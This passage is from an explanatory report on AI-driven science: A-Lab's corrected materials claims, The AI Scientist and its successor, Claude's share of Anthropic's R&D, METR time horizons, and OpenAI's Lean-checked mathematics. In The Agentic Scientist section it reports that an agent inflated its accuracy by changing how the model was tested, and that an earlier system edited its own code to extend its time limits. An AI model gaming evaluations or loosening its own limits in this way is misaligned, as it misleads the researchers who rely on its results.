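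X-ray patterns can sometimes distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered mixture of the same elements. The predicted form of Mg3NiO4, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, should have a peak near 21.1 degrees. The measured pattern had no such peak and matched a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists had studied for years. This was one of the samples people had reground by hand, so human involvement in the synthesis did not prevent the mistake.

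In other cases, X-rays can't show whether a material is new. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so swapping them barely changes the pattern. Five of A-Lab's compounds belong to the same family as Naples yellow, a long-known pigment. Leeman and colleagues argue that chemists should not conclude they have made a new material when a known one explains the data.

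The critics did not have the original measurements, so they worked from the published graphs, and they do not claim that their own fits are definitive. They accept that someone might yet make the ordered compounds by a different route, but they argue that the evidence does not show that A-Lab made them.

### The correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, soon conceded that a person could interpret the X-ray patterns better than the software had. He also said in VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* that the work was meant to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could do.

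In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, explaining that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, and not necessarily new to science. They also removed the word "novel" from the original paper's title. After re-examining the patterns by hand, they judged that the software had been right about 36 of 40 compounds and that the other four were inconclusive. They excluded one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. These changes lowered the success rate from 41 of 58 (71%) to 36 of 57 (63%).

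The correction largely supports the critics on novelty, but the two sides' views of the X-ray analysis are harder to reconcile. The critics found problems with 35 of 36 compounds, whereas the re-analysis, which outside reviewers checked, upheld 36 of 40. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as the right compound. Some of the original fits used disordered versions of the predicted structures. If the re-analysis counted those as successes, the two sides could agree about what was in the powder while still disagreeing about whether A-Lab had made what the database predicted.

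### How a wrong reading misleads the whole loop

Everything A-Lab did next depended on the X-ray analysis. One of the targets was MgTi2NiO6, in which the magnesium and nickel atoms were supposed to occupy separate positions. Leeman and colleagues think A-Lab most likely made the known version, in which the two metals are mixed. If so, the software recorded a success and stopped, whereas a chemist who wanted the ordered version would have kept trying to make it.

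A wrong reading can also affect later experiments. A-Lab keeps a list of the reactions it has observed between pairs of compounds, 88 in this study. If a recipe would lead to a mixture that A-Lab has already identified, the planning program can predict the rest of the reaction and skip the recipe. This can eliminate up to 80% of the possible recipes for a target. But if the software misidentified the mixture, the planning program may skip a recipe that would have worked.

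A laboratory can collect false successes even when its robots weigh, heat and grind correctly, and running it faster would only produce them sooner. Xu and colleagues recommend counting valid experiments and confirmed claims separately from the number of actions a system performs. A-Lab's total of 355 recipes measures how much work it did but is a poor guide to how many new materials it found.

Laboratories have responded by letting people make the final decision. According to Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, A-Lab's newer software flags ambiguous patterns for an expert to examine. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis*, a November 2026 study that used A-Lab, had human experts confirm the software's initial identifications. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), which analysed 240 syntheses,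 also had a specialist check all the automated results.

### Robin and Co-Scientist

People do the bench work for Robin and Co-Scientist, so these systems can suggest any experiment that a laboratory's staff know how to do. Eve and A-Lab are limited to experiments that their robots can carry out.

Robin's main laboratory result was the effect of ripasudil, an existing drug, on cultured eye cells. Robin's developers reported that nobody had proposed the drug for dry macular degeneration before. Ripasudil blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632, a common laboratory chemical, so its mechanism was not new.

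Robin's data analysis also relied on people. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) notes that Finch, the agent responsible, could handle only data from RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity, and flow cytometry, which measures cells one by one. Finch also needed instructions written by experts to give reliable results.

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal, and its agents generate hypotheses, debate them, rank them and refine the best. In 2025, Google's researchers reported three tests of its ideas. In one, it suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of them inhibited cancer cells in culture at doses that patients could plausibly receive. In another, it suggested targets for treating liver scarring, and drugs acting on some of those targets reduced signs of scarring in liver organoids.

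In the remaining test, Co-Scientist had to explain how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. Scientists at Imperial College London had already found, but not yet published, that the DNA travels in particles that pick up tails from a variety of viruses. Co-Scientist's top suggestion matched their finding. This was a good test of reasoning because the answer was not yet in print, but it did not produce a new finding. Much of the answer was already available, since the same group had published a paper in 2023 showing that the DNA spreads by taking tails from viruses. The missing step was that the viruses could come from different species of bacteria.

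These results show that language models can suggest ideas worth testing, but not how often their suggestions are good, because people chose which ones to test in the laboratory. Eve's nine hypotheses are more informative about the success rate, since the software selected them and the team published the failures along with the successes.

### What stops the robots

Physical problems still interrupt even the best-known autonomous laboratories. At A-Lab, work stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out during the night, and the robots can't always restart it (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). A graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, logs in from bed, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely.

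Such stoppages happen partly because most laboratory robots do not check their own work. After one programmed movement, they go on to the next even if a vial ended up in the wrong place. Chemspeed's *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026) describes a system designed to locate objects and look for errors, using a model that interprets images, so that a robot can adjust what it does next.

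Many of the instruments also cause problems because they were designed for human hands. Ceder's team once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it. At Chalmers, some of Eve's machines are not on the same network, so people carry files between them. People also move some of the plates and prepare the stock solutions.

Other limits come from the range of actions a laboratory lets its software choose. Of the 17 targets A-Lab originally failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. A chemist would usually grind the powder again and reheat it, or leave it in the furnace longer, but the planning program did not have those options. A-Lab also handles its powders in open air, which ruled out any target likely to react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water.

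Sisson reports that A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People still improve the machines and decide what A-Lab should investigate. Brunnsåker and colleagues expect better robots and laboratory layouts to eliminate most of the manual work around Eve. They are more cautious about automating the safety review, though software might one day do it by consulting databases of chemical hazards. For now, a person reads every plan before Eve can carry it out.

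## Machine-learning papers produced from idea to manuscript

A machine-learning experiment is a program. To test a new training method, a researcher changes some code, runs it on a standard data set and looks at the score. Unlike at A-Lab, there are no materials to spill or machines to jam, and a failed run wastes only computing time. A language model that writes code can therefore carry out the whole experiment and then write the paper, so machine learning was the first field in which one system covered every stage from idea to manuscript.

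The company Sakana AI developed The AI Scientist with several universities. Yamada and colleagues built one version that starts from a template, which is a program written by people, and another that works without one.

### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

A person first names an area of machine learning. A language model then proposes research ideas, each with a title, a reason to pursue it and a plan for testing it. It adds these to an archive that it draws on for further ideas. The system searches a database of published papers and discards any idea too similar to existing work.

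In the version with templates, people might supply a program that trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system plans up to five experiments and edits the program to run them in order. If a run crashes, a coding assistant reads the error message and tries to fix the code up to four times. After each experiment, the system writes notes for the paper.

The version without templates writes its own code in four stages. It gets a simple prototype working, adjusts the settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method one at a time to see which matter (an ablation study). Within each stage, it tries many programs in parallel, extending the promising ones and repairing some of the broken ones. A model that can interpret images inspects the graphs, and a program whose graphs are mislabelled or misleading counts as broken. At the end of each stage, a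 language model picks the best program as the starting point for the next. The system also repeats some experiments with different random numbers to measure how much the results vary by chance.

To write the paper, the system fills in a blank conference template from its notes and graphs. It searches the literature in 20 rounds for work to cite and writes a justification for each citation. The version without templates takes from several hours to more than 15 hours per paper. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, then grades the result.

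### Three manuscripts at a workshop

The version of the system without templates wrote three manuscripts that Yamada and colleagues submitted, with the organisers' consent, to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop was about the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had not worked, and the team gave the system this theme as its starting point.

People filtered the outputs at every stage. They chose the final three papers because the ideas suited the workshop, the code ran and implemented the ideas, and the formatting was correct. The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

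One manuscript, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6 in the first round of review, before the organisers' overall assessment. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and, according to Sakana AI, above the scores of 55% of the papers by human authors. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the paper, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The other two manuscripts did not reach the acceptance threshold.

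The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, whereas the main conference accepted 32%. At the workshop's rate, about two out of three typical submissions would get in, so having one of the three papers accepted is a slightly weak result, although three papers are too few to tell much. The team's own researchers judged one of the papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. People had picked the three from a larger set, so an unselected paper would presumably do worse.

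### The Automated Reviewer and the errors it can miss

The Automated Reviewer is a language model that reads a paper and writes five reviews following the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading conference. The same model then acts as a senior reviewer and combines the five reviews into a verdict.

The team validated the model's verdicts by comparing them with ICLR's public decisions on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and on a further set from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. The team took its human benchmark from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, in which the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees.

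| | Papers accepted by people that it also accepted | Papers rejected by people that it also rejected | Average of the two (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 83% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 papers | 83% | 48% | 66% |

The averages are the same, but the human committee often rejected papers that the other committee had accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that people had rejected. Suppose it graded 100 submissions to a conference that accepts 32. It would approve about 27 of those 32, but also about 35 of the other 68, so people would have accepted fewer than half of the papers it approved. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that automated self-evaluation tends to rate research more highly than human reviewers do.

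The reviewer is still useful for comparing large groups of papers. Yamada and colleagues used it to show that newer language models and more computing time per paper both led to higher scores. But the reviewer processes only the manuscript, so it can't check whether the code did what the text describes.

The system's known faults include incorrect implementation of the main idea, naive or underdeveloped ideas, a lack of rigour in the methods, duplicate figures and inaccurate citations. A proof checker can verify every step of an AI-written mathematical manuscript, but there is no equivalent for a machine-learning paper, so someone has to read the code and repeat the experiments.

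### The Agentic Scientist

In October 2026, Sakana AI published *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), which describes a successor system that coordinates several coding agents at once. One agent writes a hypothesis, a plan and a list of conditions that a valid test must meet, but can't run anything. Another carries out the test and checks it against the list. The agents share what they learn through a common memory. Other agents run ablation studies, write the paper with a record linking each claim to its evidence, and audit the paper's numbers against the data.

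One paper produced with a development version has passed peer review at a main conference, ALIFE 2026, with recommendations of strong accept, weak accept and weak reject. People had a large part in producing it. They chose the topic, which was training neural networks without backpropagation, and set the benchmarks and the first list of conditions. Before submission, they added 664 words and deleted 405, about 17% and 11% of the original length.

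Some of those edits changed the findings. The draft said the new method "significantly exceeds" a standard one. The researchers added proper statistics and changed this to say the two performed on par. They also removed several citations that did not support the claims attached to them and added a missing reference to the work that introduced the method.

The system also worked without such help on tasks that people had set up. In one, it started from a published method that turns a document into a small add-on for a language model, which lets the model answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. For a long document, the method makes one add-on per section and merges them, which can mix up facts from different sections. The system tried new architectures and training objectives, but they helped little, and it concluded that the merging was the problem. Weighting the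 add-ons by their relevance to the question raised accuracy to 90.8%, compared with at most 51.7% for the alternatives. Two further changes raised it to 98.0%.

That diagnosis went beyond adjusting settings. The test, however, was the artificial task of finding a four-digit number in a long text with up to four planted facts. One of the later changes also trims the text around the passage relevant to the question before making the add-on, so the system has to know the question first, whereas the original method could make the add-ons once and use them for any question.

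### Small steps from familiar ideas

Lange and colleagues say that fully autonomous research agents still have a limited "ideation radius", meaning that their ideas stay close to what they started with. The agents also tend towards hill climbing, making a small change, keeping it if the score rises, and repeating. This method can get stuck on a mediocre solution because reaching a better one would mean temporarily accepting a lower score.

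Their experiment on training a language model to solve mathematics problems illustrates both limits. The system's best training program scored 68.0% on unseen problems, compared with 47.8% for the program it started from. The system achieved this by combining techniques from recent papers and tuning the settings. This is useful engineering, but the team found no new mechanism in it.

Relying on a score also allowed a false gain. In two of three runs with one set of agents, an agent changed how the model was tested instead of how it was trained. It let the model answer each problem several times and scored the most common answer, whereas the original program had scored a single attempt. Reported accuracy rose although training had not improved. No condition on the list ruled this out, and the researchers discovered it only when they audited the code by hand. An early version of The AI Scientist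 had similarly edited its own code to extend its time limits.

Other teams report the same narrowness. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes agents that began with diverse ideas but ended up testing long lists of settings and averaging several models. Claude Code repeatedly treated a cosine learning-rate schedule, a standard way of slowing down training towards the end, as a creative breakthrough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents used hundreds of hours of graphics-chip (GPU) time on experiments for two research questions. They committed to unpromising approaches too early, even though the researchers had set a minimum time for exploration.

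One remedy would be to reward originality as well as performance, as Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind argued in a talk reported in Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026). She said agents improve quickly on open problems and then level off, while human experts keep improving. But nobody has a good way to score novelty or a promising dead end. Her stopgap is to have a language model judge what people would find interesting, which again raises the problem of validating an automated judge.

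### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Research inside AI companies seldom starts and ends with a paper, so counting manuscripts would miss most of what AI does there. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude carries out. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

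IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its internal R&D. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model graded the result on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), with assistance, collaboration and leadership in between. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

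None of the work reached full autonomy. More than 90% of it was at the level of collaboration or above, so part of the increase from under 1% to 26% may come from tasks that crossed a single boundary on the scale.

Claude graded its own role in the work, so the figure would be inflated if Claude overrates that role. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify the figure. The sample depends on written records, so it probably misses decisions that people make in conversation or alone. The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure the quality of that work.

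In a separate experiment, Anthropic had Claude propose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions and compared its proposals with the human researchers'. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing a next step is a small part of problem formulation, since someone has already chosen the project.

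METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has examined Anthropic from the inside. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding is that Anthropic's AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. This makes it less likely that the 26% merely reflects generous grading. But outsiders can't fully check the reasoning, because METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

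### METR's time horizons

METR also measures how long a task AI can complete on its own. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff first estimate how long a skilled person needs for each task in a large collection, mostly of software tasks. They then give the same tasks to an AI model and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

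Here P is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If b were 1, a model with a horizon of 20 hours would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 5 hours.

The time horizons of the best models have been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, according to The Next Web. METR published an update in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks than the original collection had, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities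 relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the times humans need to complete the tasks, some of which are estimates because nobody finished the task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 20-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours.

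Equal steps on the time-horizon scale aren't equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

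It is unclear how far results on checkable tasks carry over to research in general, so METR added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The other was grading philosophical arguments, which models did worse than people. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Success is harder to reward when it is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

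Everyday work inside AI companies also seems harder than the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. The horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the horizons from the models' scores on other tests, so the ratios are rough, but that conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

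### From finished papers to findings that others use

A complete manuscript shows that a system can carry out all the stages. A finding matters to the field only if other researchers rely on it, and so far there is little public evidence that they rely on papers written by AI. The team withdrew the workshop manuscript, so other researchers had little chance to build on it. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of research ideas, notes that the ideas AI systems produce often turn out worse than they looked when someone tries them out.

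There are some early signs of value. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that one of The AI Scientist's more creative ideas also turned up in a paper by a human researcher. The researcher evidently thought the idea was worth pursuing, and had done so independently of the system's paper.

The Agentic Scientist has produced an optimiser that others could use directly. An optimiser is a program that looks for good solutions by trying many variations and keeping the best. This one matched or beat a standard optimiser on five of seven simulated robot-control tasks that were not used during its development. Lange and colleagues have released it in evosax, a software library that Lange created. The release makes the optimiser easy to adopt, but it isn't evidence that anyone outside the team has done so.

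The open-ended study of two research questions came closer to an outside judgement, because the researchers who wrote the original papers assessed the agents' work. They were impressed by the literature review and found some minor results relevant, but the agents did not substantively answer either main question. One result concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it behave badly in general. The agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this broad effect.

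Inside AI companies, colleagues can use a result the same day without anyone writing a paper. Anthropic uses Claude's contributions to develop its next models, so the strongest evidence that people use AI-led research comes from a company that keeps its most informative data confidential.

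## Mathematical proofs

In mathematics, AI has gone further than in any other field in taking a stated problem to a confirmed finding. The finished product is a correct proof, and a program called a proof checker can quickly test whether a proof is correct. There is no such check for papers like those The AI Scientist generates.

Progress has been fast. In July 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote that high-quality mathematical research takes months or years, and listed long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards among the likely obstacles for AI (quoted in Willison, 2025). In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry after a single query. Timothy Gowers of the University of Cambridge wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal (quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's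 biggest math breakthrough yet*). In September, 10,000 AI agents showed that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. This settled one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, Quanta Magazine reported.

### What a proof checker verifies

To use a proof checker, someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, in which every symbol has one exact meaning. OpenAI uses a language called Lean. Lean's core program checks whether each step follows by fixed rules of logic from definitions and theorems it has already accepted. If any step doesn't follow, the program rejects the proof.

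Take the theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers. In Lean, the statement looks like this:

`∀ n, ∃ p, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p`

In words, for every number n, there is a prime number p larger than n. Multiplying all the numbers from 1 to n together and adding 1 gives a number that has a prime factor, p. If p were n or smaller, it would also divide the product, so it would have to divide the added 1, which is impossible. So p is larger than n. Lean checks every step, including the claim that the result has a prime factor.

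Now suppose the author types an arrow, which means "if … then", in place of the symbol for "and":

`∀ n, ∃ p, p > n → Nat.Prime p`

This means that for every n there is a number p that is prime *if* it is larger than n. Choosing p = 0 proves this, because zero is never larger than n and so the condition never applies. Lean correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem is no longer about how many primes there are.

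A checker therefore removes the need to hunt for gaps in a proof, but a person still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same point about a later OpenAI result. With prime numbers, the person has to read only one line, but with waves or curved spaces, the definitions alone can be long. The person should also check the list of assumptions Lean used, in case the author added one.

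A paper can also claim more than its formal theorem covers. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to which any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the standard sphere. Lean verified one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the six accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples. The Lean proof doesn't cover that claim.

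Within these limits, the check is about as strong as any in science. Scientific American wrote of the Navier-Stokes proof that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". The check has also become much easier to get, because AI can now translate written proofs into Lean, which used to be slow work for specialists. Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, *Transformation*, reported in November that this ability is changing the field.

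### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), they covered 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. The model solved some of these and made substantial progress on others. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. About 9% of them therefore led to a result. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt.

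A 9% success rate is useful here because the problems were open and failed attempts take little computing time, though it would make a tool for outlining cells useless. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing behind an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts took as long, all the attempts together took about 12,000 hours, or 32 for each problem solved or advanced. The failed attempts may well have taken longer, but even several times 32 hours would be far less than the months or years that Litt had in mind.

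The 9% depends on which problems OpenAI put on the list, and it includes partial progress as well as full solutions, so it does not measure how the model would do on open problems in general.

In early October, OpenAI had Lean proofs of only 300 main results for the 719 manuscripts still in the collection, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). OpenAI said it would add more as it obtained them. Until then, mathematicians had to read the remaining arguments themselves.

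The collection stood at 719 because OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts within a day. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two relied on the same faulty construction. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. A complete Lean proof can't contain such a sign error, because Lean would reject a line that doesn't follow from the one before it.

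The small number of withdrawals, three out of 722, doesn't show how many of the papers contain errors. Nobody can read 700 research papers in a day, and the mistakes found first are presumably the easiest to spot.

### The local smoothing conjecture

One result from later in October covers every step from an old problem to a checked proof. A stone dropped in a pond sends out a circular ripple. In reverse, the ripple would close in on its centre, where the water would briefly rise very high. In 1991, Christopher Sogge conjectured that such extreme focusing never lasts, so that a wave's concentration, averaged over a stretch of time, is much lower than at its peak.

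The exact version concerns how smooth a wave must be at the start to keep its peaks under control later. Mathematicians measure the peaks by raising the wave's height to a power p before averaging, so that tall peaks count heavily. They measure smoothness in derivatives, and fractions of a derivative are allowed. In n dimensions, controlling the wave at a single moment takes this many derivatives:

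(n − 1)(1/2 − 1/p)

Sogge conjectured that controlling a wave's average size over time requires almost 1/p fewer derivatives than controlling its size at a single moment, provided p is at least 2n/(n − 1), where n is the number of spatial dimensions. For a wave in two dimensions with p = 4, controlling the size at a single moment requires a quarter of a derivative, while controlling the average would require almost none.

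The Kakeya conjecture is about how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) explains it with a pencil on a desk. Spinning the pencil about its middle sweeps out a circle, but sliding it cleverly as it turns sweeps out much less area. The conjecture is that a set containing a needle in every direction may have no volume but must still have the full dimension of the space around it.

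The Kakeya conjecture is connected to waves because a wave can be built from narrow beams, each travelling along a straight tube. If tubes pointing in different directions could fit into very little space, the beams would overlap and the wave would stay tall for a long time, which local smoothing rules out. A proof of local smoothing therefore also proves the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem in the same field.

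| Date | Step | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Posed the local smoothing conjecture | Christopher Sogge |
| 2019 | Proved it in two dimensions | Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang |
| 2025 | Proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions | Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl |
| 18 October 2026 | Proved local smoothing in every dimension | OpenAI's model |
| 19 October 2026 | Completed the Lean version | OpenAI |
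| 26 October 2026 | Published both versions | OpenAI |

These dates come from *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026), and *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (爱范儿, 2026) gives the same sequence. Both reports identify the key to the proof as a new auxiliary partial differential equation, an extra equation about rates of change that the model introduced to help analyze the original one.

Producing and checking the proof took two days. OpenAI then asked outside experts how to involve other mathematicians in the result, and on their advice published the proof as the model had written it.

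### Choosing the problems and explaining the answers

In each of these cases, people had posed the problem, and often they had also worked out why it mattered. For example, the October proof is a result about waves, and its relevance to Kakeya comes from earlier work connecting local smoothing to that problem.

People sometimes disagree about how much humans contributed to a proof beyond posing the question. For Navier-Stokes, OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. Tristan Buckmaster has alleged that the company took on the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. If he is right, the company also benefited from human judgement about which problem was ready to be solved.

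Some of the techniques also came from people. The mathematician Roman Sauer, responding to the October release in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found his favourite trick in the model's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. The trick is to replace a geometric space with a certain object from another branch of mathematics. He still called the solutions "deeply creative", since nobody had thought to use the trick there.

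People have done most of the work of explaining the results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says that the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", organising groups to make sense of them. One of the results disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic problems grows exponentially with their size. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the three experts leading the group working on this result, had helped formulate the hypothesis.

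Hundreds of papers, in fields from databases to computational biology, derive limits on computing from the hypothesis. Their theorems are still valid as "if … then" statements, but the hypothesis is now known to be false, so researchers have to work out which tasks can actually be done faster and by how much. They can't use Lean to decide which of those tasks to look at first.

OpenAI turned to experts instead of Lean to check another result, on the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the force that binds quarks). A team led by a Nobel laureate in physics is working through the proof.

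### New questions and new theory

There is much less evidence that AI can pose good mathematical questions than that it can answer them. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti was already generating conjectures about networks, and mathematicians later proved some of them. The hard part is telling which conjectures are worth years of work. A proof checker can't help with that, so Litt's "unclear rewards" are still a problem here.

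The closest available measurement covers science as a whole. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a November report on more than 1,800 scientists, found that 68% had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. This figure doesn't show how many of the ideas came from the model or whether they were good. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, in which OpenAI announced free access for 100,000 academics, still described asking the right questions as the researchers' part.

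The case for theory-building is a little stronger. The auxiliary equation in the local smoothing proof is a new construction, and mathematicians often develop a theory by studying a device first invented for a single proof. But the model built this equation to answer a question it had been given. Whether the equation leads to a theory depends on what uses mathematicians or later models find for it.

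### Mathematicians' reactions

Few mathematicians dispute that the October results are remarkable. One result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Tim Santens wrote in the Proofs and Prompts collection that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". According to The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who had found one of the proofs in the release would get an instant Fields Medal.

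Mathematicians disagree about whether this work is good for mathematics. A group of professional mathematicians, formed to protect the subject from AI, objected that nobody had asked for the work and called the publication of 700 documents at once a show of power. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, shared the statement, though he may not have agreed with all of it.

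Other critics object to how OpenAI works. In August, the mathematician Fournier-Facio argued in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) that it now takes part in high-level research and should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. By October, OpenAI had taken advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study and set rules for revisions and citations. It has also promised clearer papers and money for workshops on understanding AI's results.

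Better papers would resolve that complaint, but not the worry about understanding. After AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, Brumfiel (2026) asked in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution* whether anyone would ever understand the proof. A Lean check is enough for mathematicians who mainly want to know whether the hypothesis is true so that they can build other theorems on it, but most of the work may still be ahead for those who want to know *why* the primes behave as they do.

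## Taking a drug from target to patients

The only way to confirm that a drug works is to give it to patients and wait, whereas a proof checker can test a proof quickly. So far, companies have used AI mainly early in drug development, to choose a drug's target and the molecule that will act on it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's tracker, last checked on 18 November 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed with AI. It was reviewing one, zasocitinib, though whether AI was used to discover or design it in a way that qualifies is disputed.

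### From a target to an approved drug

After choosing a biological target, researchers look for a compound that changes what the target does, then adjust the compound until it is potent, dissolves well and lasts long enough in the body. If the compound passes tests in cells and animals, the company asks a regulator for permission to test it in people.

The averages in the table come from *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a report for the US government that covers 13 areas of medicine.

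| Stage | Purpose | Average length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-clinical | Choose a target, find and improve a molecule, test it in cells and animals | 31 months | 68% |
| Phase 1 | Find a safe dose, often in healthy volunteers | 28 months | 60% |
| Phase 2 | Look for side effects and signs of benefit in patients | 34 months | 36% |
| Phase 3 | Test in many more patients whether the drug works | 38 months | 66% |
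| FDA review | Decide whether to approve it | 16 months | 88% |

Multiplying the pass rates gives 8.5%, so about one candidate in twelve reaches the market. The process takes roughly ten years, which is less than the combined length of the stages because a company can start one trial before the previous one finishes.

In the drugs described below, the known contributions of AI all fall in the first row. Hospitals and their staff ran the trials.

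### Why Phase 2 matters most

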